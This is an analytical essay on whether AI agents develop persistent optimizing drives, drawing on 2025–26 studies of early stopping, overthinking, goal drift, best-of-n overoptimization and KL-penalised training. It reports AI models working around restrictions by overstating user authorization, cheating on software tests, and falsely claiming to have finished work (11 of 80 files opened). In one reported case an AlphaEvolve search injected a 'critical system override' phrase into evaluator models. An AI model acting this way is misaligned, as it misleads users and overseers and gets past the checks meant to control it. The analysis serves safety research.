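In 2026, developers reported similar behaviour outside experiments designed to provoke it. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

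If that judgment is right, the incidents resemble the behavior in ImpossibleBench more than a drive that outlasts a task. The model was pursuing its user's goal, met an obstacle and went further than it should have. Such behavior can still be dangerous. A rate just below 0.01% would mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs, and the consequences would depend on what the agent had access to. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

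Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its model GPT-5.6 Sol in the model's system card. Cheating also disrupted an outside evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

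METR didn't consider any of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. They don't reliably measure a drive either, because METR's tests, like most tests of ability, give a model a task to pass and little reason to stop before passing. An agent that cheats to pass may not keep going once it has passed.

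## Agents that stop early or lose their goal

A general drive to keep optimizing would make agents reluctant to stop. In 2026, many people who gave AI agents long tasks complained instead that the agents stopped too early.

### Work left undone

A researcher who ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks saw them skip whole parts of the work and give poor reasons for stopping, despite strict instructions to be thorough. Sometimes an agent checked the conditions for stopping, found that they weren't met, and stopped anyway. The agents stopped early even when the task was to improve a score they could easily measure, especially if the score hadn't risen for a while. A drive for more should be easiest to see in such a task, because there is always a higher score to reach.

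In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported finishing all 80, but it had opened only 11. In a first-hand account published by O'Reilly, an AI kept postponing work to a future software release that it later admitted inventing. Within a day of admitting this, it postponed 11 of 15 code-review findings in the same way.

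These are anecdotes, and Opus 4.6 also sometimes did too much. When a user told a bot running that model "bye for now I'm busy", the bot treated this as permission to start a new set of computations. So a general drive to stop doesn't describe these models' behavior either.

### An audit of Claude Code

Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published in April 2026. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the figures, which cover 30 January to 1 April.

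| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The user also had a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the agent to continue. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but the user had added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier count of zero means little. Only 18 of the 173 cases involved stopping too soon. In another 40 the agent asked for permission to continue, and in 73 it denied responsibility for a fault. Claude itself wrote the audit from the user's logs, and by March the user was running many more agents at once, so the periods may not be comparable.

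Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes in the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

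These changes don't explain most of what the audit measured. The length limit came after the audit's data ended, the bug affected only the last week of that data, and most of the fall in file reading happened before 4 March. The release of Opus 4.6 in February and changes in the user's projects may have contributed. Anthropic's account still shows that a product setting can change how much work an agent does without further training.

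### How training can reward stopping

Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had favoured longer answers, which taught models to write more. Long answers cost more, so developers added incentives to be concise. If those incentives are too strong, Singhal said, models quietly do less than users ask. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise said that training models to save computation can conflict with users' instructions.

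A simple length penalty has the form

reward = success − c × tokens used

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose c is 0.01 per thousand tokens. An extra check that takes 5,000 tokens then costs 0.05, so it pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. An agent trained this way may skip a check that adds 3 points, even for a user who would gladly pay for it.

A length penalty also keeps training going on tasks that a model already solves. When training compares eight attempts and all eight succeed, there is normally no signal. But if four of them used 10,000 tokens and four used 20,000, the penalty gives them rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training favours the shorter attempts. Making the penalty ten times smaller would leave these advantages unchanged, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Developers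 can avoid this by discarding every group in which all the attempts succeed.

If all eight attempts fail and the penalty applies to failures too, the shortest failure gets the highest advantage. The model then learns to give up quickly on tasks it can't solve. This would fit the reports that early stopping is most common on large, difficult tasks.

A grader that checks only part of the work makes the problem worse. If it reads only the final report, an agent that opens 11 of 80 files and claims to have finished them all gets the same reward as one that did finish them. Agents may also learn to stop before they fill their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching that limit.

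An agent that confirms the user's condition isn't met and stops anyway fails the conflict test, except that it was trained toward low cost rather than profit. Early stopping is therefore evidence against a general drive for more, but not against lasting dispositions. It suggests that training can leave a disposition strong enough to override instructions, whether the reward favored doing more or doing less.

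### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, can instead reason for too long. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. If a problem no longer gives the length of a sprint, for example, nobody can work out how far the runner goes in a week, and a good response is to point this out and stop.

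| Model | Tokens on complete problems | Tokens on incomplete problems | Share of incomplete problems it declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The reasoning models often detected early that the question lacked necessary information, but then kept rereading it and guessing what the user had meant. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites cases in which models ignored an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and resumed reasoning.

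This looks more like a drive to continue. But the Qwen model in the last row learned to reason by imitating another model's answers, so it could have picked up the habit without being rewarded for it. Fan and colleagues found that this kind of training passes on overthinking.

Models also keep reasoning on questions that do have answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer at each step of their reasoning, and found that 41–52% of the tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Some of this extra reasoning is probably useful checking, since the first answer may be wrong. On problems beyond a model's ability, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models kept trying new approaches without end in 30–40% of futile attempts, while 57–68% were plausible derivations with subtle errors.

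Opus 4.6 abandoned long tasks, but at high effort it sometimes thought for too long. When a user told it to answer a hard maths problem immediately, it often reasoned anyway, though it answered immediately when the problem was easy.

The difference probably depends on how training rewarded continuing. If every training problem has an answer and there is no penalty for using tokens, longer reasoning can only help, and saying that a question can't be answered never earns a reward. For example, if another 10,000 tokens would give a 2% chance of finding the answer, continuing adds 0.02 to the expected reward. The penalty above would subtract 0.10 for those tokens, so stopping is better. This explanation fits the cases described here, but testing it would require training copies of one model with different penalties.

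Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning by cutting it off from outside, without training the model to stop. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes such methods from training that changes the reasoning a model produces. A cut-off leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't create a lasting tendency to give up.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

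If a steady drive caused an agent's failures, we would expect them to go in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by dividing them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a shop wants to keep 100 boxes in stock. An agent that always keeps 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. An agent that keeps 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but it averages 100 boxes, so all of its error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

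The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The half with longer reasoning had less consistent errors than the shorter half, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

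Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the share of error due to inconsistency fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

Long reasoning may be more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause of it, since an attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has become confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

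The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The bowl curved up to 50 times as sharply in some directions as in others, which makes the descent harder. In training, the models learned to predict the optimizer's next step from points on the optimizer's path. In the test, each model had to continue from wherever its own steps had taken it. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

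Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. If so, a persistent drive is not the usual reason agents fail on long tasks.

### Objections to the variance argument

Most of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* had a known right answer, and the models had little to gain by pursuing anything else. Hägele and colleagues say that these tasks did not meaningfully involve badly specified rewards. They warn that where a training objective does differ from what developers intend, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable. One example would be an agent trained to maximize profit without limit and then put in charge of a charity's shop.

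Error-incoherence also measures only the share of error that comes from variance, not how much harm the consistent errors do. An agent might make many harmless slips and one rare but consistent error, such as moving money to its own account whenever it can. Most of its error would then be variance, but the consistent error would do more harm.

Inconsistent results across runs can also hide a strong tendency within each run. When GPT-4o mini overconsumed, it overshot different targets in different runs, so a calculation across runs would count much of that error as variance.

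The models in the optimizer experiment learned to copy correct steps and got no reward for reaching the lowest point, so they had little chance to learn to recover from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains agents on the results of their own actions, which could teach them to do this.

### Goals that drift during a run

An agent may switch goals over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each agent then received news articles and emails favoring the other goal, but no order to switch.

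The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. With simple instructions, agents told to maximize profit had scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The agents therefore abandoned profit more easily, the opposite of what we would expect if they had a general drive towards open-ended quantities. However, the difference may have arisen because the messages for one side were more persuasive, or because the models preferred lower emissions from the start. Agents drifted much less when they were instructed to pursue only the assigned goal.

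Another of their experiments is closer to the completion test. The agents had to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to minimizing emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. They drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest tests it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks.

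After the profit phase, failing to sell the old, profitable stocks was a bigger problem across the models than buying the wrong new ones. This looks more like inertia than an acquired drive for profit.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message of filler. Most of the drift disappeared, so text length alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. Random strings don't express a profit goal, so the agents were probably continuing the pattern in their own record, as GPT-4o mini seemed to do when it overconsumed. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive. They also warn that their simulation is too simple for testing later models.

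### Ability that models leave unused

An agent can also keep its goal and put too little effort into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

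Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, so a weak model could still score 1 by making full use of its abilities.

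In this task, the models had to measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument. For a 10 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by about 1 cm, the average of four by 0.5 cm, and the average of a hundred by 0.1 cm. More measurements always help a little, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined machine could always become more certain that its car was red. Unlike that machine, the models stopped measuring while more measurements would still have helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and built a worse tower than it could have. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task.

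Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Models ranked similarly across tasks in how fully they applied their abilities, so this seems to be a fairly stable trait. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier training to keep outputs short may have competed with the task. They also couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models often invented the results of their own actions. Weaker models sometimes repeated a measurement because they were stuck in a loop, so more measurements don't always mean more effort.

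### An unnecessary key

Models can also be drawn to things that don't help with their task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

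In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a trained disposition that conflicts slightly with the instructions, but an attraction to keys is much narrower than a drive to accumulate things. Replacing the key with an object that lacks this association, such as a pebble, would show whether the model collects whatever it finds.

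Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to reconstruct its map of each maze, which was often blurred. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. These moves are consistent with a steady goal and a poor map, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't by itself show that an agent has no goal. However, the researchers had little success in changing the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so the reconstructed map may not have guided its moves.

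## Search at run time and the pressure it adds

Even when an agent stops early, the system it belongs to can keep searching if a program repeatedly samples answers from the agent and returns the one that scores highest. This run-time pressure is easier to study than a model's own dispositions, because anyone can read the program and see what score it maximizes.

### Three kinds of search

| Method | Proposals | What gets a score | What survives | What ends it |
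|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n complete answers to one prompt | Each answer | The top answer | The nth answer |
| Tree search | Possible next moves or steps | Positions or partial solutions | Promising branches | A limit on time or positions |
| Evolutionary search | Edited versions of earlier programs | The result of running each program | Better programs, for further editing | The budget, or the operator |

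In best-of-n, each attempt is generated without using the earlier ones. Tree search instead uses early results to choose where to look next. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one network picks out plausible moves and another estimates the chance of winning from the positions they lead to. The program spends most of its time on the branches that look best, then plays a move.

Tree search can also be used with language models, where each branch is a partial solution scored by a trained verifier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this search beat independent sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew. If the verifier scores a correct partial solution too low, the search drops every answer that would have followed from it, which doesn't happen when solutions are sampled independently.

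The best-known evolutionary search is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model edits the better programs in a collection, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best of those go into the next round. Usually each program is itself a search method, with a fixed time (such as 100 seconds) to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that all of this happens at run time, without training the language model on the problem. The progress accumulates in the saved programs and objects.

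One problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search had reached 110 points. AlphaEvolve reached 112 after a few days, with advice from the mathematicians about the likely shape of a solution. On a 100-by-100 grid, it raised the record from 160 to 164. Georgiev's team believes 164 is still not the maximum, and the score alone isn't enough to determine when to stop such a search.

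AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems the team tried and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

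Best-of-n changes which answers reach the user. The KL divergence between those answers and the model's own measures how large the change is, and it is at most

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking the model's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The model's answers are spread evenly over these ranks. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the density at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

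The divergence is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.93 at n = 1,024. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so the pressure grows slowly, and increasing it further soon takes a lot of compute.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, because the divergence is smaller when a model's samples repeat. Suppose a model writes heads 70% of the time and the grader scores tails higher. The best of 16 tosses is tails 99.7% of the time, but the divergence is only 1.18 nats. Even with a million tosses it can't exceed ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, because selection can at most make the result tails every time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the same levelling-off in worked examples.

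### When more search makes answers worse

Most graders are imperfect, so an answer chosen for its high score may not be a good one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how score and quality diverge. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked them with the large model, whose score counted as the true reward.

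With d = √KL, these curves fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The true reward starts at zero, and for best-of-n it peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

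| Answers sampled | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first 16 answers bring most of the benefit. The true reward later declines gradually and would not return to zero until about 24 million answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, though the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

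The two curves can't be compared fairly at equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, partly because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, a model that starts writing "however" instead of "but" has moved away from the original without scoring any better. The results looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

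For answers to get worse with more search, the proxy's errors must grow among its top-scoring answers, for example because it overrates strange answers unlike any in its training data. Random errors alone would not cause the decline. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then true quality rises on average by half as much as the score, so the answers keep improving with more search.

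### Over-optimization in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with newer models and asked how far search can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. Their theory says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once the KL divergence passes about ln M, the data limit the gain and more search doesn't help. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise that limit by at most 4.6 nats, enough to justify sampling about a hundred times as many answers.

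They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M accounted for 57%. But ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data for that proxy are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. It states that as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, whatever the true reward is. This is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.95th. Best-of-n returns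 a good answer 20% of the time at n = 1, 1% at n = 10, 25% at n = 1,400 and almost never at n = 20,000. The claim does hold if true quality rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, which may be common. Still, an operator looking for the best n should test a wide range and not stop at the first decline.

Their main remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. Increasing λ helps as long as score and true quality have positive covariance among the answers being picked, so the best λ is where that covariance reaches zero. Finding it requires true scores for some answers, from people or a better grader. In a test where the proxy score was wrong only for the 5% of answers it rated highest, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

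*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that soft selection helped less in a test on robots. With 75 candidate actions and one type of error in the predicted movements, soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn the curiosity reward into a penalty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its prediction error is large on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

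| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the source of its training data. On the other two tests, the program did best by picking the most typical answer without using the reward model. This suggests that the reward model was unreliable on those problems, and a penalty can only partly make up for that.

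### Winning, or winning by more

In Go programs, the pressure a search applies can depend on whether its score has an upper limit. AlphaGo's search maximizes the chance of winning, which can't exceed 100%. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that programs of this type play suboptimal moves once they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

Suppose each extra point doubles the odds of winning. In an even game, one point raises the chance of winning from 50% to 67%. When the odds are already 1,000 to 1, it raises the chance from 99.90% to 99.95%, a difference that errors in the program's estimates can easily hide. The search still examines as many positions, but its estimates provide almost no basis for choosing one safe move over another.

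Maximizing the average margin would remove the slack, but it could also lead a program to give up a certain win for a small chance of a larger one. A move that wins by 60 points 10% of the time and loses by 5 points the other 90% has an average margin of +1.5 points, so the program would choose it over a move that guarantees a win by half a point.

KataGo, the Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), scores both winning and the margin of victory or defeat. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, while the margin adds or subtracts at most 0.5 (later 0.4), so turning a certain loss into a certain win is worth more than any gain in points. The margin term follows an S-shaped curve, so a point matters most near the middle. At the start of each search, the program centers the curve on the final margin it currently predicts.

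If KataGo predicts a 30-point win, a 31st point is therefore still worth pursuing. The margin term is bounded within every search, but its reference moves with the program's lead, so the pressure to gain another point lasts until the game ends. An agent that tried to beat last month's profit every month would face the same kind of pressure. The comparison with AlphaGo isn't a controlled experiment, since the programs' networks also differ, but the different scores their searches maximize are a direct reason for the difference in play.

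### Exploiting a faulty evaluator

Georgiev's team gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind the first door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and then opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

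AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap models misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The language model then wrote notes proposing prompt injection, meaning text designed to override another model's instructions. A question containing a system error message and an instruction for the guard to answer truthfully earned $103. One containing the phrase "critical system override" earned the full $110.

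In another game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning an inexpensive model that had access to it. Some phrasings tricked the model into revealing the function, and the best programs became those that did this fastest. The team then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers.

Neither case requires the language model to have a lasting wish to cheat. The loop selected whichever edits scored higher, and it would have done so with any source of edits that sometimes produced a trick. The model did recognize the weakness and suggest attacking it, but it had been asked to raise this score.

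### Searches with a sound checker

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts the goal of finding the program with the highest score with the goal of finding a proof that a checker accepts. The second goal gives a search a clear end, because no proof can be more valid than one the checker has accepted.

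A sound checker matters most when the goal is impossible. Suppose 1% of attempts at a problem are right, and a faulty checker accepts those plus one wrong attempt in every thousand attempts. If the search stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is right about 91% of the time. But if the problem has no solution, every accepted answer is wrong, and a search of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of producing one. With a sound checker, the search would use up its budget and return nothing. Coding agents face a similar problem when their tests contradict each other and they can edit those tests.

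A sound proof checker guarantees only the statement it receives. If someone leaves a condition out of that statement, the search can prove the wrong theorem. Some of AlphaEvolve's results also could not be checked this way. Georgiev's team used another system, AlphaProof, to produce a Lean proof for one family of constructions in three dimensions, but had to check the four-dimensional case by hand.

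A yes-or-no result also gives a search little guidance. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that, without a smooth, carefully shaped score, program search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a problem about touching cylinders when they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the ones that touched.

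Developers can combine a helpful score with a strict final check. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, the search can rewrite only four functions of a program, and each program gets at most 1,000 calls to a geometry routine. Once the program can make no more calls, a separate evaluator that the search can't edit recomputes the score of every candidate the program returned.

### Look-ahead inside the weights

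Switching off the outer search program removes the pressure it adds, but a network may have learned to search without it. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the network alone and found that in some positions it considers future moves before choosing one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly by position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned priors about which moves are usually good can override this look-ahead.

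Networks can learn to plan without ever having had an outer search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that pushes boxes onto targets. Its internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and helps cause them. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo. The researchers showed that training rewards this circling, though it might look aimless to an observer.

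Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly worked out the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Parts of the network's memory store the direction in which a box should move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and suppresses them at obstacles. Its training was model-free, so it is a concrete case of Gwern's earlier argument that a method which only reinforces actions can produce a system that plans.

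Planning ahead is different from having a persistent drive, however. A network that looks 50 steps ahead to get boxes onto targets has nothing left to plan once the boxes are there. These studies show that the ability to pursue a goal can be in the weights, but they didn't test whether the network would keep pursuing anything after it solved a level. Researchers could test this by leaving the network running in a finished level and checking whether it still formed plans to move the boxes.

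### How long search pressure lasts

The selection pressure from best-of-n sampling ends with each request, and the next prompt starts from the same model. An evolutionary search can last much longer, because an operator can save its programs and resume from them a month later. If the score had no known maximum and spending had no limit, the search would continue indefinitely, even with a model that would have stopped after one attempt.

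Search pressure can also affect a model's weights if developers train the model on the search results. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, trained its network to match the move probabilities that its tree search produced. Leela's network learned in a similar way, which may explain some of its look-ahead. Developers have also trained language models to reproduce the answers that best-of-n selects.

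A model trained to reproduce its own best-of-16 answers perfectly would end up at most 1.84 nats from the original and stay there. Applying best-of-16 to the new model with the same grader would be equivalent to best-of-256 on the original, because the best of 16 winners is the best of all 256 answers. A third round would be equivalent to best-of-4,096. With the invented constants above, the true reward peaks at 147 answers, so the second round would already be past the peak. After the last round, the model would keep giving answers that the grader overrates, but nothing in the procedure would push it towards higher scores.

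## Ways to give an objective a stopping point

Repeated rounds of best-of-16 training would keep moving a model away from its starting point, because nothing in the procedure sets a limit. Developers can add a limit to the training, the goal, or the way an agent chooses between plans.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual limit is a charge for distance. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method, a reward model scores each response and a reference copy of the model supplies a KL penalty. Training then maximizes

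average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference copy and β is the price of each nat of divergence. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total. That requires r − β ln(π/π₀) to be the same for every response, where r is the response's reward, and so

π* ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

Suppose 1% of the reference copy's responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

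| β | Share of rewarded responses at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With the penalty, training raises this share up to the value in the table and lowers it if it goes higher, instead of pushing it towards 100% forever.

The formula gives a policy only if the values of π₀ × exp(r/β) add up to a finite total. Suppose π₀ is a trading policy whose profits follow an exponential distribution with an average of $10. With β = 20, the best policy earns $20 on average, and with β = 11 it earns $110. At β = 10 or below, the total is infinite and there is no best policy, because shifting more probability to larger profits always raises the objective. If the chance of a large profit shrinks only as a power of its size, the total is infinite for every β. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so it always has an optimum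 as long as every reward is finite. In DPO, a unanimous preference implies an infinite difference in reward, so the optimum lies at infinity even though β is constant.

The penalty limits an average across responses, so a rare response can still become much more likely. Raising one response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence. The optimum may also lie past the point where higher scores mean better answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

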